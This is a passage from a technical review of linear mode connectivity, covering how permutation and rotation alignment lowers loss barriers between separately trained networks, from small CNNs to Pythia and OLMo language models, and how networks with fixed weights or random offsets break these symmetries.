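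This helps only if the inputs to a layer point mostly in the leading directions. Ito and colleagues found that this was generally true in the hidden layers of the smaller networks. They also measured alignment with a score that is 1 when all the singular vectors match and close to zero when they are unrelated. The score was close to zero without matching, and for VGG11 and ResNet20 it rose to at most about 0.2 after matching. It was higher for directions with large singular values than for all directions together. In wider networks, a smaller share of the singular values was large, and matching aligned the leading directions better even though the score for all directions fell.

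Matching also aligned ResNet50's leading directions, with a score of about 0.5, but the inputs to its layers didn't consistently point in those directions. Ito and colleagues suggest that this mismatch contributed to the failure at the midpoint. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the inputs or the alignment separately. It also doesn't explain why the straight-through reorderings lowered the barrier for VGG11 and ResNet20 while leaving the singular vectors almost unaligned.

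### Rotating vision transformers closer together

Zhang and colleagues compared matching methods on two pretrained vision transformers, measuring distance over the whole model. Their method, which uses rotations in the attention layers, reduced the distance more than either of two permutation-based methods, one of which changed only the feed-forward layers. Rescaling queries against keys, and values against outputs, reduced it further.

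Unrelated weights would probably show the same ranking. For one GPT-2 layer with normally distributed weights, the estimates above suggest that reordering the hidden units reduces the distance by about 3%, and that reordering them and rotating the heads reduces it by about 6%. A larger reduction from rotations therefore doesn't show that the two models have similar attention heads. Zhang and colleagues fit each rotation to a pair of heads with the same index, although the order of heads is arbitrary in independently trained models. Pairing the heads first, as Li and Shen do, could bring the models closer.

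Reducing the distance barely improved the averaged model. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 7.60% to 10.22%, about the same as random guessing among the ten classes. Adding the rescaling brought the models closer, but accuracy was still only 10.19%. More elaborate merging methods were more accurate without matching, and matching added only about 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also matched each layer separately and kept the merged model that did best on validation data, so part of these gains could come from choosing among several models.

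They also merged language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights on different datasets. Such models are usually close together already, which leaves less for matching to correct. For the 12-layer RoBERTa, matching barely changed the results of plain averaging. For the 24-layer DeBERTa, it had no effect on emotion classification, but it raised the score for recognizing names in an unfamiliar dataset from 10.8 to 23.3 out of 100.

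## Whether separately trained networks are one solution after alignment

Two networks trained from different random starting weights usually have a high loss barrier between them. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the barrier arises because each run orders its hidden units differently. Ainsworth and colleagues informally state the conjecture as follows: most networks that SGD finds belong to a set whose members can have their units reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. If this is true, SGD finds a single large low-loss region, and seemingly separate solutions lie in reordered copies of it.

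The loss barrier formula given earlier takes the loss at each point on the line between two networks and subtracts a linear interpolation of the two end losses. Ainsworth and colleagues, and Li and Shen, subtract the average of the end losses instead. The two versions agree when the end losses are equal. If the end losses are 2 and 3 and the loss changes linearly between them, the interpolated version gives a barrier of 0 and the averaged version gives 0.5.

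For a language model, an averaged barrier of b means that perplexity at the worst point is e^b times the geometric mean of the perplexities at the ends. A barrier of 0.1 raises perplexity by about 11%, and a barrier of 5 multiplies it by about 150.

### Reordering alone

Entezari and colleagues supported the conjecture by randomly reordering the units of a single trained network. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024) reports that the barriers between these reordered copies had a similar distribution to the barriers between independently trained networks. This is what we would expect if independent runs found reordered copies of one network, but the evidence is weak because unrelated networks could have barriers of the same size.

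Ainsworth and colleagues searched for the reorderings directly. Besides weight matching, they tried two other methods. Activation matching pairs units that respond alike to the training data, and the straight-through estimator adjusts the reordering to lower the loss at the midpoint. All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on handwritten digits. For ResNet20 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, weight matching removed the barrier only when the networks were much wider than usual. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 times the usual width as an example of what earlier studies needed. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied dataset, Ainsworth and colleagues lowered the barrier by 67% with matching.

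Theory also suggests that width helps. Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units that learn to imitate a fixed network. As m grows, the barrier after reordering falls, rises, then falls again. For large enough m, it falls in proportion to 1/√m, so halving it takes about four times the width. Unlike the (1/m)^(2/n) rate for matching random weights, this rate doesn't get worse as the number of inputs n increases.

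The conjecture covers only networks that SGD finds. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed low-loss weight settings that can't be connected by a low-loss line under any reordering, but SGD didn't produce these settings. So if trained networks have no barrier after reordering, the training method must be part of the reason.

Reordering alone has worked less well for transformers. Verma and Elbayad aligned BERT language models in 2024 by pairing units with correlated activations. This lowered the barriers but didn't remove them, as Theus and colleagues note in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*.

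### Learning the rotation from the loss

Theus and colleagues also rotated the residual stream, and they used the training loss to choose the rotation. Their method, called learned matching, starts from the result of weight matching and repeats four steps:

1. Apply the current reorderings and rotation to network B.
2. Average the result with network A, giving A a share of between 40% and 60%.
3. Compute the loss of the averaged network on a batch of training data.
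4. Adjust the reorderings and the rotation to lower that loss.

A gradient step would normally turn a permutation or rotation matrix into one that is no longer a permutation or rotation. The method therefore stores unrestricted matrices and transforms network B with the nearest permutation or rotation to each one. This way, the transformed network always computes the same function as the original B.

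Theus and colleagues tested this on vision transformers with six layers and a width of 256, using four random seeds, and on two small GPT-2 models with six layers and a width of 512. They measured the barriers on test data. In the permutation-only version, the residual coordinates can change order but can't rotate.

| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
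| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The rotation accounts for most of the improvement over weight matching. Learned matching hardly changed the order of the heads and hidden units, but it rotated the residual stream further, mostly by angles of less than 45 degrees. Learned matching also needed weight matching as a starting point, since without it a barrier remained after 15 passes through the training data.

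For the GPT-2 models, the remaining barrier of 0.41 raises perplexity by about half. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied a similar alignment to GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights, using five datasets and five random seeds. The average barriers for models trained with AdamW ranged from 0.26 to 0.45, so the remaining barrier isn't specific to one pair of models.

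The zero barriers for vision transformers may involve a larger weight space than the original one. Theus and colleagues represent each attention head by its query-key and value-output products instead of its four matrices. If they interpolate linearly between these products, the midpoint of two rank-32 products generally has rank 64. The heads in these vision transformers have dimension 32, so they can't represent that midpoint.

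### Pretrained models with up to 7 billion weights

Li and Shen extended learned matching to public models. They kept the order of heads and hidden units that weight matching found and trained only the continuous symmetries, which are the rotation and scale of the residual stream and the maps inside each head. Their method, dual learned matching, transforms both networks instead of only one.

| Models | No alignment | Weight matching | Dual learned matching |
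|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vision transformer, large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia 160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia 410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia 1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3.74 | – | 0.18 |
| HuggingFace 1.8B | 7.50 | – | 0.55 |
| OLMo 7B | 8.10 | – | 1.53 |

Weight matching barely lowered the barrier here and sometimes raised it, although it had removed most of the barrier in the small vision transformers that Theus and colleagues studied.

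The paired models had different training data. In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on a text collection called the Pile and the other on a version without duplicates. One of the HuggingFace models was trained on the Pile and the other on educational web pages. The OLMo pair is OLMo-7B and a sister model called Twin-2T. Li and Shen don't say whether paired models started from the same random weights, which matters because networks that share the early part of their training often have a low-loss line between them without any alignment (*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, 2026). The high barriers before alignment show that these pairs have no such line, but a shared start could still have made them easier to align.

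OLMo is an exception to the low barriers. Its perplexity is about 11 at either end of the interpolation line and 52 at the midpoint. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialization and the course of training could all contribute. Different data alone doesn't prevent a fairly low barrier, since the HuggingFace models had one despite being trained on very different text.

Li and Shen mention that rotary positions restrict the query-key maps, but they don't explain how they applied this restriction. The omission hardly matters for the 160-million-weight Pythia model, because the barrier is the same without those maps. The aligned models at the ends of the line also had nearly the same perplexities as the originals (71.3 and 64.7, compared with 71.2 and 64.1).

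### Training the line itself

Applying a symmetry to the weights of either end model preserves that model's function but changes the function of every model on the line between the two. Learned matching can therefore train the models in the middle of the line by choosing which symmetry to apply.

The perplexities in Li and Shen's experiments suggest that this happened. For the billion-weight Pythia pair, they were:

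| Position on the line | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WikiText perplexity | 17.7 | 13.0 | 16.2 | 22.3 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 17.6 |

The models near the ends are better than the end models. A likely reason is that Li and Shen chose the symmetries using text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then measured perplexity on the test set of the same collection. The search used about 410 million tokens. For the 160-million-weight Pythia model, it could adjust nearly 900,000 dimensions through the residual rotation and value-output maps alone. The end models were not adapted to Wikipedia text in this way.

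The reported barriers therefore understate how much the loss rises along the line. For the billion-weight pair, the loss rises by 0.54 from its lowest point to its highest, but the reported barrier is 0.23. For the 6.9-billion-weight pair, the rise is 0.48 and the barrier is 0.18. A fairer test would compare the line with end models that had also trained on WikiText.

The merged models did much worse on other tasks, so a low barrier on one kind of text doesn't guarantee a low barrier on another. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original billion-weight Pythia model answered 83.9% correctly and the merged model 64.4%. On PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical situations, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

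This problem is smaller in the experiments of Theus and colleagues, because the end models had already trained on the data used for matching. But we still don't know how much of a low barrier comes from similarity between the networks and how much from the search. Neither paper reports a control that aligns two networks trained on different tasks. If learned matching lowered the barrier between those networks nearly as much, a low barrier would be weak evidence that two networks had found the same solution.

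### Low barriers between different functions

Networks can have no barrier between them and still compute different functions. Ainsworth and colleagues showed this with two networks trained on different parts of CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 classes. One network's training data was 20% images from the first 50 classes and 80% from the other 50, and the second network's had the opposite proportions. After weight matching, an average of the two networks had a lower test loss on all 100 classes than either original, because averaging combined the different things they had learned.

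A dip in the loss along the line between two aligned networks can also show that they differ, even if they trained on the same data. If alignment had made their weights identical, the loss would be the same everywhere on that line. On handwritten digits, averaging the aligned networks' weights gave a lower test loss than either network had, so they weren't copies of each other.

Fehlauer and colleagues measured diverging predictions between language models, which is more direct evidence that the models compute different functions. Aligning such models can show at most that their functions lie in the same low-loss region.

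### Aligning three or more networks

If all trained networks lay in one region, aligning two of them with a third should also align them with each other. Connectivity between pairs doesn't guarantee this. Sharma and colleagues therefore distinguish two claims about a set of networks:

- **Weak connectivity** allows a different reordering for every pair. With ten networks, there are 45 pairs and up to 45 separate reorderings.
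- **Strong connectivity** requires one reordering per network that works for every pair at once. With ten networks, we can keep one fixed and choose only nine reorderings.

Strong connectivity requires the alignments to be consistent, so that reordering A to match B, and then B to match C, has the same effect as reordering A to match C directly. A single low-loss region requires strong connectivity, but most experiments have tested only the weak version. Sharma and colleagues point out that the formal version of Entezari's conjecture is stronger than either, because it requires one reordering of each network to remove its barrier to every other network in the set, without any change to the others.

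To test strong connectivity, Sharma and colleagues trained three image classifiers, A, B and C, aligned A and B separately with C, and measured the barrier between A and B. The barrier was much higher than when they aligned A and B directly, but it fell as the networks became wider. *Mode Combinability* (2023), however, reports low loss and high accuracy on the line between two networks aligned with a third. One of its examples uses a ResNet20 at 40 times the usual width, so width may partly explain the difference.

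Ito and colleagues found that alignments from weight matching carried over to a third network better than reorderings learned from the loss. Theus and colleagues suggest that learned reorderings can fit the loss surface around one pair too closely. This concern also applies to the learned matching that produced the lowest barriers for transformers. Theus and colleagues, like Li and Shen, aligned only pairs, so their results support weak connectivity.

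Other methods align several networks at once. In *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries*, Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2025) note that Ainsworth and colleagues said little about more than two models, and they present STE-MM, a search method that extends the straight-through estimator to several models. Crisostomi and colleagues extended weight matching in 2024 so that the reorderings from network A to B, B to C and C back to A cancel out.

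### When a search fails

A barrier that remains after alignment doesn't prove that the networks lie in different regions, because the search may have missed a better alignment. For example, Sharma and colleagues pruned two aligned networks by repeatedly removing the smallest weights and retraining. Weight matching on the pruned networks left a high barrier, but the reordering found before pruning gave a lower one, so weight matching had missed a better reordering.

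Li and Shen's results also depend heavily on the search. Transforming both networks gives no more freedom than transforming one. If we rotate A's residual stream by G_A and B's by G_B, a writing matrix on the line is

t W_A G_A + (1 − t) W_B G_B = [t W_A + (1 − t) W_B R] G_A,

where R = G_B G_Aᵀ. The expression in brackets is the line we would get by leaving A alone and rotating B by R. The final G_A rotates every network on the line in the same way, which changes none of their functions. The same argument works for the reading matrices and for the maps inside the heads.

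Transforming both networks nevertheless lowered the barrier for the 160-million-weight Pythia pair from 0.27 to 0.18. When Li and Shen transformed only one network and also described the starting point differently, the barrier was 0.41. These searches covered the same copies and differed only in how gradient descent moved among them, so even 0.18 may be higher than the lowest possible barrier.

Ainsworth and colleagues conclude that the conjecture is essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width, because there are too many reorderings to check. A failure such as OLMo's is therefore hard to interpret. The models may lie in different regions, or the search may have stopped too early.

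### Alignments that carry over to other networks

The best evidence for a single region comes from alignments that also work on networks that weren't used to find them. Sharma and colleagues trained two VGG-16 image classifiers from different starting weights, aligned them at the end of training, and applied the same reordering to earlier checkpoints of the two runs. Without alignment, the error rate at the worst point on the line between the trained networks was about 70 percentage points higher than at the endpoints. With the reordering, this gap was only 3 to 8 points throughout training.

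Sharma and colleagues also restarted training from checkpoints of each network with the data in a different order. When they restarted after about the fifth pass through the data, the permutation that aligned the original networks also aligned the new ones.

Alignment even transferred information about which weights matter. Iterative pruning produces a mask, a list of the weights to keep. Sharma and colleagues took a mask from one network, applied it to the aligned copy of the other, and retrained that copy from its early weights. The copy matched the full network's accuracy with as few as about 7% of its weights. Without alignment, the mask failed at every level of pruning.

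These results are hard to explain as a product of choosing an alignment to lower the loss along the line between two networks, because neither weight matching nor activation matching minimizes that loss. They suggest that corresponding units have similar roles in both networks. But the evidence comes from image classifiers, and networks whose units have similar roles can still compute different functions.

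### Matching experts

Mixture-of-experts models replace a feed-forward block with several smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each expert contributes to a token. The experts can appear in any order, as can the hidden units inside each one. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) also describes a continuous symmetry. Adding the same vector to every expert's gate weights changes all the gate scores by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. This shift can move the weights any distance without affecting the loss barrier between two networks, because it cancels at every point on the line between them.

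Their method first matches the experts, then the units within each matched pair. It compares experts using products such as AᵀA, where each row of A holds one unit's incoming weights, because reordering the rows doesn't change the product. Four experts can be ordered in 24 ways, and the method usually chose one of the best few.

After matching, Tran, Bui and colleagues found low-loss lines in vision transformers and GPT-2 models. However, they trained only the experts and gates from different random starts. The rest of the transformer was the same in both models, so the residual streams already had the same coordinates. The experiments show that independently trained experts can be aligned inside a shared model, which is easier than aligning two whole transformers.

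### Different optimizers

Most alignment experiments use the same optimizer for both networks. Zhang, Kim and colleagues compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer that makes the singular values of each update roughly equal. The two optimizers leave different patterns in the weights. In one layer, the stable rank (the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value) was 61 for AdamW and 140 for Muon.

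They joined models by a path of two straight segments and trained the bend, the point where the segments meet, together with the alignment. On the path between an AdamW model and a Muon model, the loss was 3.51 at the AdamW end, 3.48 at the Muon end, and no higher than 3.55 at the points they report. For models that shared an optimizer, the bend lowered the average barriers to between 0.01 and 0.06. But the bend is an extra network with freely adjustable weights, so this is much weaker evidence of similarity than a low-loss straight line.

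Zhang, Kim and colleagues also prove that the two optimizers can favor solutions separated by a barrier that no path avoids. The following small example uses their construction. The training inputs are (3, 1), (−3, 7) and their negatives, all with target 1. The network has two ReLU units and no biases. A unit can respond to only one input from each opposite pair, so the two units must divide the four inputs between them. Apart from swapping the units, there are two ways to do this. With both outgoing weights equal to 1, they are:

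| Incoming weights | Function | Largest incoming weight | Length of each weight vector |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| (1/4, 1/4) and (−1/4, −1/4) | absolute value of (x_1 + x_2)/4 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| (1/3, 0) and (−1/3, 0) | absolute value of x_1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With weight decay, AdamW keeps every weight below a fixed size if it converges, while Muon limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix. For a suitable strength of weight decay, only the first solution satisfies AdamW's limit and only the second satisfies Muon's. Rescaling the units doesn't change which solution each limit favors.

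To get from one solution to the other, a unit has to switch from responding to an input to responding to its negative. As it switches, it responds to neither, and the other unit can respond to only one of them, so the network outputs 0 for at least one input whose target is 1. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, it must therefore reach at least 1/2 on any path. At the midpoint of the straight line between the weights in the table, the loss is 1, whichever way we order the units.

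The barrier disappears if the network has four units. Two of them can compute the first function and the other two the second. We can then lower the first pair's outgoing weights from 1 to 0 while raising the second pair's from 0 to 1. This is a straight line in weight space, and the loss is zero all the way along it.

### Solutions that use different features

The two functions in this example agree on all the training data, but only the first depends on x_2. At (0, 4), the first function gives 1 and the second gives 0. With four units, the networks have no barrier between them even though they still compute different functions. Extra width can therefore remove a barrier by making room for both solutions, without making them more alike.

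In 2023, Lubana and colleagues used this kind of comparison to study larger networks. According to *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026), they described how a model makes its predictions by which input changes leave its output the same, and then related mode connectivity to how similar models are in this respect.

Ainsworth and colleagues cite Juneja and colleagues' *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, the study of fine-tuned language models mentioned earlier, as showing that barriers can remain even between networks that start from the same pretrained weights. The models had probably learned different ways of doing the task, which would fit the link between barrier height and accuracy on a harder test set. Differences in the order of units are an unlikely explanation, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little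 for units to swap roles.

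## Networks built without the symmetries

One can change the architecture before training so that its units are no longer interchangeable. If differences in unit order cause the loss barrier between independently trained networks, two runs of such an architecture should have a low barrier between them without any alignment after training.

### Fixing some of each unit's weights

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, built such networks by making some weights untrainable. For each unit, they choose a random subset of the incoming weights and fix them at random values. The subsets differ from unit to unit, but every training run uses the same subsets and values. The weights of a layer are then

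M ⊙ W + (1 − M) ⊙ F,

where M is 1 for trainable weights and 0 for fixed ones, W contains the trainable values and F the fixed values.

In a layer with two inputs and two GELU units, fixing the first weight of unit 1 and the second weight of unit 2 at 1 rules out swapping the two units. Their incoming weights are (1, p) and (q, 1), so a swap would require p = q = 1, which makes the units identical. With ReLU units, one fixed weight each isn't enough. For positive q, relu(q x_1 + x_2) = q relu(x_1 + x_2/q), so unit 1 can compute unit 2's output up to a factor of q. With two or more nonzero fixed weights per unit, the rescaled weights match the fixed values only by coincidence.

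For deep networks, Lim and colleagues prove that no permutation symmetry remains if the subsets are all different and the fixed values are zero. The inputs have a fixed order, and no two units in the first hidden layer have the same pattern of missing connections, so reordering the units would change which connections are missing. The same argument then applies to each later layer in turn. The proof doesn't cover nonzero fixed values. In practice these had to be large, typically with a standard deviation of 1, compared with about 0.03 for the trainable weights.

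A simpler idea is to fix only the biases, at a different value for each unit. In a tanh network, this would confine training to one of the wedges described earlier. When Lim and colleagues tried it on ResNet20, the barrier was between 3.8 and 10.6, compared with 3.3 for the standard network.

They also tested an asymmetric activation, x ⊙ sigmoid(xF), where F is a fixed random matrix. Because F mixes the entries of x, reordering them before the activation gives a different result from reordering them afterward.

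### Barriers and Bayesian training

The table shows how much the test loss at the midpoint exceeds the average test loss at the two ends. Each figure is an average over at least five pairs of networks.

| Network and data | Standard | Standard, aligned | Asymmetric activation | Fixed weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.188 | −0.006 | 0.117 | −0.012 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
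| ResNet20 at 8 times the width, CIFAR-10 | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |
| Graph network, citation data | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

Fixing weights lowered the barrier more than aligning standard networks did, perhaps because the alignment search missed better permutations. A sizable barrier remained for ResNet20 at its usual width.

The networks with fixed weights were not especially close together. In a comparison of graph networks, fixing weights reduced the distance per weight by only 9%, although it lowered the barrier from 1.45 to 0.07. Small ResNets with fixed weights were farther apart than standard ones.

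Fixing weights also made training harder. A standard ResNet reached 70% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 11 passes through the data, while the most asymmetric version needed 72 passes. In a separate set of 20,000 small ResNets, average test accuracy was 73.8% for the standard networks and 64.0% for those with fixed weights.

Lim and colleagues expected Bayesian training to benefit as well, because a Gaussian approximation covers only one of a standard network's reordered copies. The largest gain was on CIFAR-10, where the accuracy of a 16-layer fully connected network rose from 13.5%, barely above chance, to 55.2%. With eight layers, accuracy rose only from 56.4% to 57.1%, and ResNet20 stayed at about 82%. On CIFAR-100, a wider ResNet20 improved from 56.8% to 58.4%.

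The missing copies may not explain these gains, because leaving them out doesn't change the predictions if the copies don't overlap. The large fixed weights could instead make deep networks easier to train, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that these weights may affect the loss surface in ways unrelated to symmetry. Another of their experiments also suggests a cause other than the missing copies. They trained models to predict an image classifier's accuracy from its weights. One of these models ignores the order of the units by design, so permuting them doesn't change its predictions, but its R² rose from 0.855 on standard classifiers to 0.936 on classifiers with fixed weights.

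### Random offsets and weight decay

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, keep all the weights trainable. Their method, called syre, adds a fixed random offset θ_0 to the weights and applies weight decay to the trainable part θ:

L(θ + θ_0) + γ‖θ‖².

In terms of the weights that the network actually uses, φ = θ + θ_0, this is L(φ) + γ‖φ − θ_0‖². The network can therefore still compute the same functions, and each has the same equivalent copies as before. But weight decay now pulls φ toward θ_0 instead of zero, so the copies have different penalties. In the two-weight network, with an offset of (0.1, 0.1), the squared distance to the offset is 1.62 for (1, 1) and 2.42 for its equivalent copy (−1, −1).

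Swapping two units is a reflection, because it reverses the difference between their weights and leaves their sum unchanged. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a random offset of any size removes all reflection symmetries from the penalized loss if there are only countably many of them. Continuous symmetries can include uncountably many reflections. For example, if the loss depends only on the length of a two-dimensional vector, reflecting the vector across the line through the offset changes neither the loss nor the penalty. To remove such symmetries, Ziyin and colleagues also scale the weight decay slightly differently for each weight.

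In an attention head, the offset alone usually singles out one rotation. Finding the rotated copy with the smallest penalty is the same problem as rotating one head to match another, with the offset in place of the second head. The solution is unique if the matrix M in that calculation has full rank.

Syre is mainly meant to keep training from getting stuck at weight settings with identical or inactive units. For this, Ziyin and colleagues recommend offsets about a hundredth the size of the usual initial weights. Offsets this small probably wouldn't make separate runs converge to the same copy, because the difference in penalty between two copies is proportional to γ times the size of the offset. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) reports that syre networks could be averaged about as well as networks with fixed weights in a test on MNIST, but that successful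 averaging depends on larger offsets.

### When units can still trade places

Bürgin and colleagues explain why removing a symmetry in theory may not remove it in practice. A layer's inputs often vary mainly within a low-dimensional subspace, and on such inputs two units with different fixed weights may still be able to compute the same functions. Whether the symmetry is removed in practice then depends on how large their trainable weights have to be. They define the realization cost of a function for a given unit as the smallest norm of trainable weights with which that unit can compute the function on the data.

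Their example has two units and inputs with four entries. The inputs depend on only two numbers, s and t:

x = (s, εs, t, εt), with ε between 0 and 1.

Unit 1 can use only the first and fourth entries, and unit 2 only the second and third. All other weights are fixed at zero. To respond to s, unit 1 needs a weight of 1 on the first entry, while unit 2 needs a weight of 1/ε on the second. To respond to t, unit 1 needs a weight of 1/ε, while unit 2 needs a weight of 1.

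| ε | Sum of squared weights if unit 1 computes s and unit 2 computes t | The same with the roles swapped |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 200 |
| 0 | 2 | impossible |

The units have different connections in every row, so the architecture has no permutation symmetry. But when ε = 1, swapping their roles carries no penalty, and nothing biases separate training runs toward one assignment. When ε = 0.1, both assignments are still possible, but weight decay strongly favors the first.

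In general, suppose the inputs lie in a k-dimensional subspace, and let the columns of U be an orthonormal basis for it. A unit's response to these inputs depends only on a, the projection of its full weight vector onto the subspace. If f is the vector of the unit's fixed weights and the diagonal matrix D marks which weights are trainable, the squared cost is

(a − Uᵀf)ᵀ (Uᵀ D² U)⁻¹ (a − Uᵀf),

provided the inverse exists. Fixed weights can therefore make units different in two ways. They can make some directions more expensive than others through D, or give each unit a different starting point Uᵀf.

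Differences in D matter little when the data are spread evenly over many input entries, because a unit can get the same information from other entries. Bürgin and colleagues tested this by copying each of two numbers into one to ten entries of a 20-entry input. Each incoming weight had a 15% chance of being trainable, and the rest were fixed at zero. The barrier was low with one entry per number, where only about 2% of units can use both numbers, and high with ten, where about 65% can.

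Large nonzero fixed weights are more effective because they move the starting points apart. The penalty for swapping two units is then roughly proportional to the squared distance between their projected fixed weights. With m units in k dimensions, the smallest such distance shrinks like m^(−2/k), so when k is small, some units are almost bound to be close together. Bürgin and colleagues tested this with layers of 64 units on artificial data with 128 entries, using fixed weights with a standard deviation of 1.

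| Dimension of the data, k | 64^(−2/k) | Drop in training accuracy at the midpoint |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.016 | 46.4 points |
| 8 | 0.35 | 15.7 points |
| 32 | 0.77 | 6.1 points |

The trend fits the theory, although each result comes from only two pairs of networks.

Lim and colleagues proved that no permutation symmetry remains in the networks whose fixed weights were all zero. On MNIST, these networks also had high barriers, as standard networks did, and alignment lowered the barriers about equally well for both. As the fixed weights grew, leaving the units in their original order became nearly as good as the best reordering found by activation matching. Large fixed weights therefore make corresponding units in separate runs take on similar roles.

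Large fixed weights can also lower barriers by dominating a ReLU unit's input. Training then rarely changes whether the unit is active, so its output varies almost linearly along the line between two networks. Bürgin and colleagues prove that the deviation from linearity shrinks at least as fast as β^(3/2), where β bounds the size of the trainable contribution relative to the fixed one. This doesn't require the units to have matching roles, so a low barrier between such networks is weaker evidence about standard networks than it first appears. A network that stays close to its random fixed weights can also learn fewer features.

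### Near-copies and the exact count

A standard layer of 512 units has 512! copies of each weight setting under reordering, while a layer with fixed zeros has only one. In the MNIST experiments, however, separate runs ended up with their units in different orders in both kinds of network. The exact count leaves out alternative weight settings that behave almost identically on the data.

Low-dimensional inputs can also add continuous freedom to standard networks. Suppose the inputs to every feed-forward block of the smallest GPT-2 stayed within a 700-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional input space. Each hidden unit's incoming weights could then change in 68 directions without affecting the model's outputs on those inputs. Across 12 layers of 3,072 units, that would be about 2.5 million dimensions, compared with the 1.35 million from exact symmetries. These changes are not symmetries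 of the function, because they would alter the outputs on inputs outside the subspace.

Real inputs usually have some variation in every direction, which turns exact agreement on the data into approximate agreement. Bürgin and colleagues bound the difference. If two ReLU units with incoming weights w_1 and w_2 agree once the inputs are projected onto their k main directions, the mean squared difference between their outputs on the original inputs is at most

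2(‖w_1‖² + ‖w_2‖²) τ,

where τ is the mean squared length of the part of the inputs that the projection removes. With weight vectors of length 1 and τ = 0.001, the bound is 0.004. The number of near-copies therefore depends on the data and on how much error one tolerates, and the exact symmetries give only a lower bound on a network's redundancy.

*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* treats LayerNorm, biases and tied weights as perturbations that make a continuous symmetry approximate or reduce it to a smaller group. These perturbations can be so large that the transformed network is no longer a near-copy of the original, as with the sign flips that drastically changed GPT-2's logits.

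### Transformers

Bürgin and colleagues also fixed weights in a vision transformer with eight layers, a width of 384 and six heads per layer. On CIFAR-10, fixing weights at zero left the barrier about as high as in the standard model. Fixed weights with a standard deviation of 1 substantially raised accuracy at the midpoint between the two trained models, but it remained well below theirs. Increasing the standard deviation to 2 made the model harder to train.

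The barrier probably remains partly because this method was designed for hidden units and leaves much of the freedom inside attention heads. The experiment used eight fixed weights per unit. With a head dimension of 64, these weights place 2 × 64 × 8 = 1,024 conditions on a head's query-key map, which has 4,096 entries. About 3,072 dimensions of equivalent query and key weights therefore remain in each head. Removing them all would take at least 32 fixed weights per unit.

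*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) targets the rotations in attention heads by adding random query and value biases, redrawn for each batch, to a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. Rotating the weights then changes the attention scores, because these biases are not trainable and so cannot rotate along with the weights as learned biases can. For any one query bias, rotations that leave its direction unchanged still have no effect. With 64 dimensions per head, these account for 1,953 of the 2,016 dimensions of rotation, but a new bias in the next batch generally rules out most of them. The change greatly improved training with a memory-efficient optimizer, making it competitive with SOAP, which uses more memory.

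Ziyin and colleagues found that syre also helped a vision transformer. It kept the model's features at full rank and raised its accuracy in settings where ordinary weight decay made the features collapse. Neither they nor Silverstein and colleagues averaged separately trained transformers, so they did not test whether two language models could be averaged without alignment if their hidden units, heads and residual coordinates were all fixed in place.
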